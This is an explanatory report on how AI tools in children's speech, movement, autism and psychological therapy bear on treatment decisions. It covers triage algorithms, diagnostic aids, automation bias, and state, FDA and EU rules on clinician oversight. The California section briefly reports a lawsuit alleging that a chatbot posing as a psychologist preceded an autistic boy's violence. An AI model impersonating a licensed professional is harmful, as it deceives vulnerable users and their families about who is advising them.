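# Keeping treatment decisions with the therapist when AI is used in children's therapy

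## AI in children's therapy and the decisions at stake

Children's therapy includes speech and language therapy, occupational therapy, physiotherapy, behavioural therapy for autism and child psychotherapy. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now scores children's speech and movement, writes up sessions, proposes goals and weekly hours, and runs practice exercises at home. In this report, "system" means any such product, whether it classifies, predicts, writes text or controls a device, and "therapist" means any qualified professional who treats the child. Long waiting lists explain much of the interest in AI. *An AI Tutorial for Speech and Language Therapists* (Oliveira-Buckley, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75,000 children in England were waiting for speech and language therapy in May 2024.

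A treatment decision is a choice that changes the care a child gets. These decisions include the diagnosis, the goals, the method, the number of hours, when to move to harder work, whether to refer the child elsewhere and when to end therapy. An AI system can now supply part of the judgement behind nearly all of them, though the evidence is very uneven.

### One episode of therapy, step by step

A doctor might refer a four-year-old boy to a children's mental health agency because he says little, strangers struggle to understand him, he hits other children at nursery and he mostly plays alone. The agency has more children than appointments, so it must decide whom to see first. For agencies in Ontario, Canada, Stewart, Withers and Poss (2026), in *Service Urgency for Children and Youth*, built an algorithm from the screening records of 17,564 children aged 4 to 18. It is a decision tree that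 uses a series of branching questions, on matters such as danger to self or recent violence, to assign each child one of seven levels of urgency. They trained it on the screeners' own ratings of how soon each child needed a full assessment, not on data about which children later came to harm. It can therefore make the screeners' judgements more consistent, but it can't check them against what happened to the children. Some children whom the screeners wanted assessed the same day got low scores, which is why Stewart and colleagues want the tool to support clinical judgement and not replace it. The University of Cambridge (2025) has described plans to use linked routine data to identify a child's needs before anyone writes a referral.

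To assess the boy, a speech therapist can record him talking and use speech recognition to produce the transcript, which is slow to do by hand. In a year, he could also take a tablet test of sentence comprehension that five-year-olds complete alone, with up to 25 in a classroom taking it at once. Oliveira-Buckley and colleagues see a use for such tools in screening whole schools, since developmental language disorder affects about two children in a class of 30 and neither Ireland nor the UK screens for it nationally.

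Movement assessment can begin in the first months of life. *Experiences Among Health Care Personnel with Remote General Movement Assessment* describes a practice in which parents film their baby for a few minutes with a phone app, and trained observers look for the movement patterns that predict cerebral palsy. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* presents software that estimates the risk from infant videos. The argument for the software is earlier detection, since a trained physician can see the signs by ten weeks of age, but diagnosis typically comes between 6 and 24 months, near or past the end of the best period for therapy.

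For the boy's diagnosis, his clinic might use Canvas Dx, an autism aid for children from 18 months to six years. It combines a parent's questionnaire, an analysis of video of the child and a clinician's questionnaire, and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate". In its April 2025 clearance letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) states that Canvas Dx is an adjunct to diagnosis, not a stand-alone test. In the study behind its first authorisation, only about 32% of children got a definite answer, and the rest went back to the clinician undecided. The April 2025 clearance also lets the manufacturer retrain the model and change its thresholds under an agreed plan without a new application, so the product may behave differently next year. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists another autism aid, EarliPoint Assessment, cleared on 5 March 2026.

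If a boy is diagnosed with autism, someone has to write goals for him. A 2024 study by Rakap and Balikci, cited by Oliveira-Buckley and colleagues, found that ChatGPT significantly improved the goals that special education teachers wrote for autistic preschoolers. But a better-written goal can still be wrong for the boy if, for example, it is about naming colours and his parents care more about mealtimes.

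The choice of method and hours weighs heavily on the family, above all in applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a behavioural therapy for autism that professionals often prescribe for many hours a week. Rule-based software, such as the speech therapy system SPELTA, can already recommend exercises, but recommending hours is harder. In *Toward Intelligent Rehabilitation Program Management*, Luca, Onu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies, most of them outside children's therapy. They found that the technology is mature for adjusting a device or an exercise within a session but still emerging for planning a whole programme, although one model they describe adapts the intensity of rehabilitation to the patient's performance over time.

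The results from therapy sessions themselves are more encouraging. *AΙ-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, includes a trial of Superpower Glass, a wearable device that recognises facial expressions and tells an autistic child in real time what emotion they show. The children's social communication improved significantly. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* reports that a robot assistant worked with 29 children over 73 speech therapy sessions, with outcomes comparable to those of therapist-led sessions.

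Apps for practising speech at home between sessions have had mixed results. In *Self‐Supervised App‐Based Speech Training for Children With Speech Sound Disorder* (Strömbergsson, Edlund and colleagues, 2025), four Swedish children aged four to six used a game that rates each word they say from one to five stars. They were meant to play for 15 minutes a day, five days a week, for three weeks. The training did not make any of them more accurate at producing the target sounds, though two improved slightly on words they had practised. The dose may have been too low. Each child averaged between 39 and 55 words per session, including words they only heard, while published recommendations are for at least 50 to 100. An Australian app, *SayBananas!*, did better in two earlier studies with 10 and 45 children.

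*Implementation of a Generative AI-Powered Digital Interactive Platform for Clinical Language Therapy* reports a pilot in which gains also varied with how long children used the software. Of the 19 children who finished, only the five who used it for more than 15 hours in six weeks made significant gains. The pilot had no comparison group, and families who manage that many hours may differ in other ways.

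At the progress review, the therapist asks whether the treatment is working and can consult the app's log, but the log can mislead. For one of the Swedish boys, called Adam in the study, the app stored 50 recordings over 12 training sessions, of which 36 were usable. His accuracy appeared to peak in the tenth session, at a higher level than in any of the separate tests, but that peak was based on a single recording. In the tests, his accuracy on words he had not practised fell.

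Discharge is the step with the least evidence behind it. In *Transforming Pediatric Physiotherapy*, Ziab, Mazbouh and colleagues (2025) suggest that ChatGPT can help physiotherapists refine how often a child comes, how exercises progress and when therapy ends, by referring to similar clinical scenarios. They acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from adults and that others have applied it to children without checking whether it holds for them.

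### Who holds the decision

Decision authority is the right and the practical ability to make a decision, change it and answer for it. A physiotherapist who answers for the speed of a walking robot but has no password to change its settings lacks this authority. Decision support systems are designed only to inform or advise the person who makes the decision. For example, a tablet test reports that a girl understands fewer complex sentences than other children her age, and her speech therapist decides whether to treat her.

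With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a goal drafted by software enters the boy's plan only once his therapist accepts it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the practice game makes the words harder by itself, but the therapist sitting beside the boy can pause it.

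Some people use these terms more loosely. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, a 2024 paper that compares psychotherapy software with cars, gives adaptive cruise control as its example of a human in the loop. But the car brakes without the driver's prior approval while the driver watches, which makes the driver a human on the loop. A clinic that finds "human in the loop" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask what the product does without prior approval.

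A therapist's power to approve or reject an AI's advice can have no effect if she always approves it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the lack of an alert as reassurance, despite other available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is doing something wrong because the system advised it. For example, a speech therapist hears a boy say "tea" for "key" but moves him on to harder words because the program gave him five stars. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a child psychotherapist notices that a girl has stopped eating lunch but does not ask about it because the risk screen shows no alert. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists automation bias among the main risks of AI in psychological work, along with the loss of professional skill.

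### Four categories of automation in psychotherapy

Products vary a great deal in how much of the work of therapy they take over. *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2026) sorts psychotherapy systems into four categories, A to D.

In category A, people write all the content in advance, and an algorithm picks what the patient sees. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology* describes one example, COMPASS, a chatbot for adolescents with type 1 diabetes. It delivers 14 prewritten lessons on self-compassion over two weeks and scans the replies for emotions and words that signal risk.

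Category B turns the software on the therapist. It summarises and rates the session and gives feedback, something human experts rarely have time to do. The Utah members of the team are developing such tools with SafeUT, the state's text-based crisis line, according to the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*

A category C system makes suggestions while a human therapist delivers the care. It may prompt the therapist to show more empathy or to ask about something the client just said.

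In category D, the system generates the treatment and talks to the patient, with varying degrees of supervision. One system for children that comes close is a robot assistant that uses ChatGPT to help those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) through their homework. A panel of therapists has tried it in simulations.

The authors see the greatest risk in category D. Language models can invent information, carry biases and respond unpredictably, and an autonomous system exposes patients directly to those faults. Vivek Srikumar, the computer scientist on the team, asks why anyone would deploy "the riskiest version of a tool" when lower-risk ones, such as note-taking software, already make clinicians' lives easier. For the other categories, the Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* reports that the authors consider the level of clinical risk, the evidence,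 the complexity of the judgement and whether a human is available as backup.

On those criteria, a scripted chatbot is fairly safe for teaching a coping skill, because a person wrote every line, but much less safe for a teenager who discloses something the scriptwriter did not foresee. In category B, a wrong rating affects the child only if the therapist changes the treatment because of it. In category C, the therapist decides whether to use each suggestion, so the child's protection depends on the therapist's readiness to ignore bad advice. Imel's enthusiasm for category B deserves slightly less weight because he co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services.

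The framework is useful mainly because patients, and even health systems, often do not know which kind of product they have. It fits the other therapies less well. In the Swedish speech game, people chose every word, as in category A, but a model judged the child's answers. The categories also describe products, while authority applies to individual decisions, and the same category C assistant could suggest both a kinder phrase and a doubling of weekly hours. A rival scheme, *AI Agents Are Coming*, ranks systems in five stages by what they are technically able to do, up to therapy without a therapist, but does not settle what they should be allowed to do.

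### What is different about a child

A child's baseline changes more than an adult's, so the same behaviour can be ordinary at one age and a warning sign at another. Many young children say "t" for "k" while they learn to talk, and this becomes a disorder only when it persists past the age at which others have stopped. The Ontario algorithm accounts for such differences by first splitting children by age. Screeners had rated 7.1% of children aged seven and under as needing assessment within a week, against 17.9% of those aged 12 and over. The relevant signs also differed by age, with nightmares counting in the youngest group and family breakdown among those aged 8 to 11. Development also makes progress harder to measure, because children improve even without therapy. A system that attributes every gain to its own exercises will tend to recommend more of them.

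A parent consents on the child's behalf and then often carries out much of the treatment. Preschoolers in speech therapy usually need practice at home to reach a useful dose, and parents report unclear instructions and trouble finding the time. Parents are also a main source of information about the child, since they film the baby and fill in the questionnaires. A system that advises parents directly can therefore change the treatment without the therapist knowing. Ziab and colleagues give a sample exchange in which a parent asks ChatGPT whether it is all right to miss some sessions because of travel. ChatGPT sensibly recommends keeping to the schedule if possible and says the therapist may suggest activities to do at home, but this is still advice about how much therapy the child gets.

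An adult who feels worse after talking to a chatbot can say so or stop, but a four-year-old with few words may be unable to report that an exercise hurts or that a robot frightens him, and he did not choose to come to therapy. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a 2026 study of emergency triage, notes that communication with children is often limited, so staff rely largely on caregivers' reports and their own observations. Software that receives only the child's words or scores has neither of these sources of information.

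The last difference is in the training data, since most available speech recordings come from adults. Children's speech varies more, both between children and within one child, and it changes fast. Dadgar, Ennis and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-driven technologies for managing pediatric speech and language therapy*, reviewed 30 studies and found a shortage of recordings of children, with and without speech disorders, in nearly all of them. The research focused much more on detecting disorders than on treating them. Of the 30 studies, 21 aimed to detect a disorder and nine built games for practice.

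### How a note can steer a decision

An AI system can influence a treatment decision without making it, even when used only for note-taking, which Srikumar gives as an example of a lighter use. Products such as Heidi and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot already draft clinical notes in healthcare, and Oliveira-Buckley and colleagues expect speech therapists to use similar tools for session summaries and progress reports.

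Suppose the boy now has 20 hours of ABA a week. At the end of a session, his mother mentions that he has begun to hide under his bed before the therapist arrives. The software drafts a note that accurately lists the skills he practised, the percentage he got right and the plan to continue, but omits what his mother said. The therapist, who has another child waiting, reads the draft, finds no mistakes and signs it. Six weeks later, her supervisor reviews the case from the notes, sees rising scores and keeps him at 20 hours a week.

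Nobody asked the software how many hours the boy should have, and the note took effect only when the therapist signed it. But checking a draft mostly means checking the sentences in it. Someone who was in the room may notice a false sentence, but nothing in the draft points to a missing one. The supervisor, who had full authority over the hours, was not in the room, and she decided without the fact most likely to have changed her decision.

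Tired therapists also leave things out when they write their own notes, and a good AI draft may keep details they would have forgotten. But software that tends to drop what parents say at the door can make the same omission for every child in the clinic.

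## Checking which decisions law and professional rules reserve for clinicians

The drafted note that left out what the boy's mother said would not have broken any rule on AI in Illinois. State law allows software to write therapy notes if a licensed professional takes full responsibility for them. It forbids software from deciding treatment by itself, but doesn't address what a note omits. Laws like this cover only some professions, so before reviewing its software, a clinic has to check which licences its therapists hold.

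### The Illinois Act, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. Its full text, *Public Act 104-0054*, begins with a general ban: nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A further clause lists four things that a licensed professional may not allow AI to do:

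1. make therapeutic decisions independently
2. communicate therapeutically with clients
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third prohibition has an exception for human approval. A psychologist may accept a plan that software drafted for an anxious girl after reviewing it (a human in the loop). The second prohibition still bars her from letting a chatbot counsel the girl, even if she watches and stands ready to interrupt (a human on the loop).

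The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly, to include emotional support, feedback on behaviour and working with a client to change treatment goals. COMPASS, the chatbot that teaches self-compassion to adolescents with diabetes, would probably fall under the ban if an Illinois psychologist assigned it, even though people wrote every lesson. The first prohibition is harder to apply because the Act does not define an independent decision. For example, a program for children with phobias might move a boy from pictures of dogs to videos when his fear rating drops. The psychologist set the rule and the software applied it, so a lawyer could argue that either one made the decision.

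The Act permits AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and logistical messages that contain no therapeutic advice. It also permits "supplementary support", which includes keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside resources and analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, subject to a professional's review. If the software records or transcribes a session, the family must first consent in writing. The example of anonymised data fits children's therapy poorly, because a therapist tracking a child's progress needs to know which scores belong to that child. The list of examples is open-ended, so a progress graph for a named child may still count as supplementary support, but a clinic can't be sure.

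The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and circumstances. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company can therefore keep selling an app that teaches breathing exercises in Illinois if it doesn't present the app as therapy.

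### Which therapists the Act covers

The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Its list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and psychiatric nurses. The list ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide such services, "except for a physician".

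A speech therapist who teaches a boy to say "key" instead of "tea" is not treating his mental health and holds none of the listed licences, so the four prohibitions do not apply to her. They also do not apply to a physiotherapist who sets the speed of a walking robot. It is less clear whether they apply when the speech therapist treats a girl with selective mutism, who talks at home but never at school. Selective mutism is an anxiety disorder, so treating it could count as improving mental health.

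Behaviour analysts, who design and supervise ABA, are the group for whom it is hardest to tell whether the Act applies. Their work aims to change behaviour, and Illinois licenses them, but the Act does not define "behavioural health". A cautious clinic would treat them as covered, particularly since software is most likely to recommend a number of weekly hours in ABA.

The four prohibitions do not apply to paediatricians, because they are physicians. If a paediatrician and a psychologist in the same clinic both use software to draft a plan for the same child, this Act requires only the psychologist to review it. The Act also allows only a "licensed professional" to offer therapy, and its definition of that term excludes physicians, so a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all. Legislators can hardly have intended that, but the text leaves the position of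 doctors largely unsettled.

### Nevada's stricter rule and its schools

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, is stricter. A mental health professional may not use AI in connection with care that she provides directly to a patient, except for administrative support such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes. The bill has no exception like Illinois's for a treatment plan that a professional reviews and approves. A psychologist who used AI to draft a plan, arguing that this is not care provided "directly to a patient", would risk her licence, because a breach is unprofessional conduct for which her licensing board can discipline her.

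Nevada also requires the professional to review AI-assisted session notes for accuracy. In that review, the professional would more readily notice a false score in the boy's note than a missing remark by his mother.

Nevada's closed list of professionals includes psychiatrists, psychologists, some social workers and psychiatric nurses, marriage and family therapists, clinical counsellors, addiction counsellors, and trainees in those fields. It does not include speech therapists, physiotherapists, behaviour analysts or paediatricians.

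A separate clause bars companies from supplying an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be mental or behavioural health care if a person provided it, and from claiming that a system can give such care. The fine is up to $15,000 per violation. If a product treats behavioural disorders, a behaviour analyst could therefore be allowed to use it even though its maker may not sell it in Nevada. The clause is harder to apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which was not programmed specifically for therapy.

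Public schools in Nevada, including charter schools, may not use AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may still use it for administrative tasks, or in line with a policy that the state's Department of Education must write. The policy must include a method for checking how accurate and effective the AI is. This requirement, which the Illinois Act lacks, is valuable because a rule about who approves an AI's advice does little good if the advice is usually wrong.

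Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law began as a narrow ban on AI counselling in schools and became a sweeping restriction that could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Evidence has to settle whether such a treatment exists for children, but the objection to the law's structure is fair, because a psychologist who finds a well-tested AI program for childhood anxiety can't use it with a patient in Nevada, however closely she supervises it.

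### Why published counts of "bans" disagree

Published lists of states with similar laws differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states, adding Utah but omitting Colorado and Maine. He includes only laws whose text he could read on an official source. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) includes Utah, Colorado and Maine but not Rhode Island or Vermont. Only Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee appear on all three lists.

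The lists also group very different laws together. Utah's 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI and restricts what they can do with users' data. Tennessee's law covers how companies present a product.

| State | What the law forbids | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy without a licensed professional; four uses of AI by those professionals | 3 of 3 |
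| Nevada | Supplying AI built to give mental health care; nearly all clinical use by listed professionals; AI in place of school mental health staff | 3 of 3 |
| Tennessee | Presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | 3 of 3 |
| Utah | Running a mental health chatbot without disclosing that it is AI; selling users' health data | 2 of 3 |
| Colorado, Maine | Therapy chatbots, by Ruder's count | 2 of 3 |
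| Rhode Island, Vermont | Therapy chatbots, by Ruder's count | 2 of 3 |

Tennessee's law concerns how companies describe their products, so it doesn't guide a therapist who uses software to choose a child's goals. A therapist in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island or Vermont should read the statute itself rather than rely on headlines about chatbots. She needs to know whether it names her profession and whether it restricts her own use of AI or only what companies sell.

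Laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users, add to the confusion. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that these laws focus on disclosure, safeguards for minors, crisis procedures and false claims to offer licensed services. Colorado and Rhode Island have also passed such laws, which take effect in 2027. All these laws bind the companies that run the chatbots, so they matter more to teenagers using chatbots on their own than to therapists choosing software.

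### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 903, which is similar to the Illinois law, by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) describes a June version of the bill that banned AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or judging how urgently a person needed psychotherapy. The July amendments allowed all of these with a licensed professional's "review and approval". They also deleted an exemption for any tool that the FDA had cleared. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the July text applied the same condition to AI that talks directly with clients. That seems hard to apply in practice, because a psychologist who approved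 each of a chatbot's replies before a child read it would gain little over writing to the child herself.

The psychologists' and family therapists' associations that sponsored the bill argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and ethical accountability, and that it can't reliably pick up the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. They also pointed to companies that advertise "AI therapists". Several lawsuits by parents were also part of the background to the bill. In one, the parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that he became violent towards them after talking to a chatbot that posed as a psychologist. Such cases are a strong argument against unsupervised chatbots for children, but weaker evidence about software that a therapist has chosen and can switch off.

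The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association replied that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI. They also feared that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. Their argument about existing law is stronger for advertising than for clinical work. A 2025 law already forbids AI products in California from implying that a licensed professional provides their advice, but it does not address whether a psychologist must read a treatment plan before adopting it.

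Their second point resembles Newsom's main objection. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he found the restrictions too broad, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results, and that he invited further work on protecting professional judgement. If a clinician had to approve every rating from the Ontario urgency algorithm, an agency would lose some of the time the tool saves, and children would wait longer. But the clinician could also catch urgent cases that the algorithm rates too low. A narrower bill might have required approval only for low scores, or only where the screener disagreed with the algorithm.

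On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for a licence holder. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI's advice. He objected that it would have the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven of nine union-backed AI bills and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health care workers.

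AB 1979 strengthens the clinician's right to make treatment decisions, but a physiotherapist may stop using that right if her manager questions her every time she departs from the software's plan.

### When the FDA regulates the software

US federal law starts from the product instead of the profession. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

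1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, so advice given straight to a parent does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program could meet all four criteria if it recommends a hearing test for a child who is late to talk and shows the guideline and the entries in the child's record behind that advice. The child's doctor can then read the guideline and disagree. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to relax its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to check the reasons for it.

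With Canvas Dx, the autism aid that the boy's clinic might use, a paediatrician can see the questionnaires that went in and the "positive" that came out, but she can't retrace how the trained model got from one to the other. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device. EarliPoint, which tracks where a child looks while watching videos, fails the first condition as well, because it analyses a signal from the child.

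FDA clearance means that the agency accepted the evidence for only one stated use of a product, on children like those in the maker's application. The doctor still makes the diagnosis when using a cleared device. A product without clearance can be legal, since note-taking and scheduling software usually needs none.

### What the EU asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and EU device rules require this assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

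The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The article also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The physiotherapist locked out of her walking robot's settings would not meet this requirement, because she lacks the authority.

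Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028. Either way, a clinic that buys a system in December 2026 can't assume the system meets Article 14, but it can write the same requirements into the contract. The article requires that a person be able to intervene but doesn't require approval in advance. A game that automatically gives a boy harder words could comply if his therapist can see what it is doing and stop it.

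### Insurers that cut therapy hours

None of these rules stops an insurer from reducing a child's therapy. If a behaviour analyst asks for 20 hours of ABA a week and the insurer agrees to pay for 10, most families will get 10. The insurer has then in effect made a treatment decision, and an algorithm may have recommended it.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that. Any AI used in an insurer's reviews must use the child's own clinical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. An insurer's program that gives every autistic five-year-old the average number of hours would therefore break both rules, because it would make the decision itself and use only group data.

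Texas passed a similar limit in 2025 that bars automated systems from making any part of a denial decision. But state insurance laws like these generally do not bind employers that pay for their staff's health care themselves, as many large American companies do, so a family should ask who funds its plan before relying on the state's protection. SB 1120 also doesn't stop a reviewer from signing whatever cut the software proposes, so its value depends on how closely the reviewer reads the file.

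### What the professional bodies expect

The Illinois and Nevada laws do not cover speech therapists, so the limits on their use of AI come mainly from professional codes. The code of ethics of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association requires independent, evidence-based clinical judgement. It also forbids certified members from delegating tasks that need their professional skills to assistants or other people who lack those skills. That rule is about people, so it applies to software only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a speech therapist who could not let an assistant choose a child's goals would struggle to justify letting an app choose them.

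The Behavior Analyst Certification Board's code, in force since 2022, also relies on general duties. Behaviour analysts must base treatment on an assessment of the client, involve the family and keep checking whether the treatment works. An analyst who adopted a program's recommendation of 20 hours a week without asking the boy's mother how he was coping would breach those duties even if the advice was good.

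In 2025 the American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI under which psychologists remain responsible for their final decisions and should critically evaluate AI output before using it. The association had argued in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the laws that stop unqualified people from calling themselves psychologists should also apply to chatbots.

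All of this guidance leaves the final check to individual therapists, many of whom may not be ready for it. Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* cites a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members were moderately or very concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. Under SB 903, clinicians would have had to use AI properly, and employers that required or authorised it would also have had to make sure that its use complied with the law.

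### Five proposed uses

1. A psychologist lets software draft a treatment plan for an anxious girl, then changes two goals and approves it. This meets the Illinois rule on plans. In Nevada it probably breaks the law, because drafting a plan goes beyond administrative support.

2. A public school in Nevada has a chatbot hold the first conversation with any pupil who asks to see the counsellor. This breaks the school rule, since the chatbot is doing part of the counsellor's job. If a company built it for that purpose, the company has broken the law as well.

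3. A speech therapist in Illinois assigns a game that scores a boy's "k" sounds and moves him to harder words. The Illinois Act does not apply to ordinary speech therapy. The game can't use the federal exclusion for decision support, because it advises the child and not a professional, so whether the FDA treats it as a device depends largely on whether its maker claims that it treats a disorder. The therapist's code of ethics still makes her answer for his progress.

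4. An insurer's program in California cuts a child's ABA from 20 hours a week to ten, and no clinician looks at the file. This breaks SB 1120. If a physician reviews the child's history and makes the same cut, it can be lawful.

5. A paediatrician in Illinois diagnoses autism solely because Canvas Dx returned "positive". The four Illinois prohibitions do not bind her, since she is a physician. But she has used the device outside the purpose that the FDA authorised, which was to add to her own assessment, and she would have to defend the diagnosis under the ordinary standards of medical care.

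## Comparing the accuracy of therapists and AI systems

The paediatrician who diagnosed autism solely because Canvas Dx returned "positive" would have a better defence if the device were more accurate than she is. Whether software or clinicians judge better depends on the decision. A program may transcribe a boy's speech nearly as well as a second speech therapist would and still have no sound basis for setting his weekly hours of ABA. A clinic therefore has to compare the two one decision at a time, first checking what the researchers counted as a right answer.

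### What counts as a right answer

Many studies count software as right when its answers match those of experts. This works well for judging a recording of a child saying "key", because trained listeners mostly hear the same sounds. A stricter test checks predictions against what happens later, for example whether a girl got worse as her psychologist expected. Such studies take months or years and are scarce in children's therapy. The easiest standard to apply is past practice, because the records already exist. It counts software as right when it recommends what therapists prescribed before, which treats every old prescription as correct.

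If a study uses the therapist's transcript as the standard for accuracy, the therapist scores 100% by definition and the software can at best match that score. A study can show that the software was right and the therapist wrong, or that both were wrong, only if it uses an independent standard, such as a later outcome.

### How well therapists predict without help

Psychologists were comparing clinicians with formulas long before modern AI. In a typical study, both get the same facts about a person and predict something researchers can check, such as a diagnosis or a relapse. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the clinicians in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians clearly beat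 the formulas in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health, using 67 studies from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were more accurate than clinicians by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A formula's main advantage is that it weighs the same facts in the same way every time. But it can't use a fact that nobody entered, such as a mother's remark that her son hides under the bed before sessions.

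Therapists seem to be especially poor at predicting that a client will get worse. In *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked therapists which of 550 clients would end therapy worse off than they began. The therapists named three clients, only one of whom got worse, while 40 clients got worse in total. A statistical rule based on the clients' own questionnaire scores caught most of the 40, though it also raised false alarms. The clients were not children, so the exact figures may not apply to children. But a child's therapist has the same reasons to be optimistic, and a young child is less able to correct her.

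If therapists miss deterioration, regular reports on how the client is doing ought to help. Bickman, Kelley and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Routine Feedback to Clinicians on Mental Health Outcomes of Youths* (2011), with 340 young people aged 11 to 18 at 28 sites in ten US states. They randomly assigned each site to give clinicians feedback from questionnaires either every week or every 90 days. The young people at the weekly sites improved faster. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations by their own ratings, 0.24 by the clinicians' and 0.27 by the caregivers'. It was stronger where clinicians opened more of the reports.

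Bergman and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in a 2018 Cochrane review. They found six randomised trials of feedback in therapy for children and adolescents, with 1,097 participants, and judged the evidence too weak and inconsistent for a firm conclusion. Feedback is inexpensive and probably worth having for teenagers who can fill in a questionnaire. For a four-year-old who speaks little, the parents would have to provide the scores.

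Formulas do badly when the event is rare. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people accurately overall, but their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was close to zero. Suppose an event happens to 10 of 10,000 teenagers, and a model detects 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of the rest. It will flag eight of the ten, but also 999 others, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Clinicians have no good alternative, because half a century of research found that even the best-established risk factors for suicide predict it little better than chance.

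### Speech recognition in Korean children

Speech sounds allow a more direct comparison. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders*, tested a speech recognition model on 30 children aged three to seven at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. Its developers took a model trained on 436,000 hours of adult speech and trained it further on 93.6 minutes of speech from 95 Korean children. The 30 children named pictures from two standard tests. Two speech therapists independently transcribed each word, a third person settled disagreements, and the researchers compared the result with the software's transcript. A full evaluation by hand takes two hours or more, so accurate software would save a lot of time.

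Therapists commonly diagnose a speech sound disorder from the percentage of consonants a child gets right. The software and the therapists agreed very closely on this overall score, at 0.984 on one test and 0.978 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

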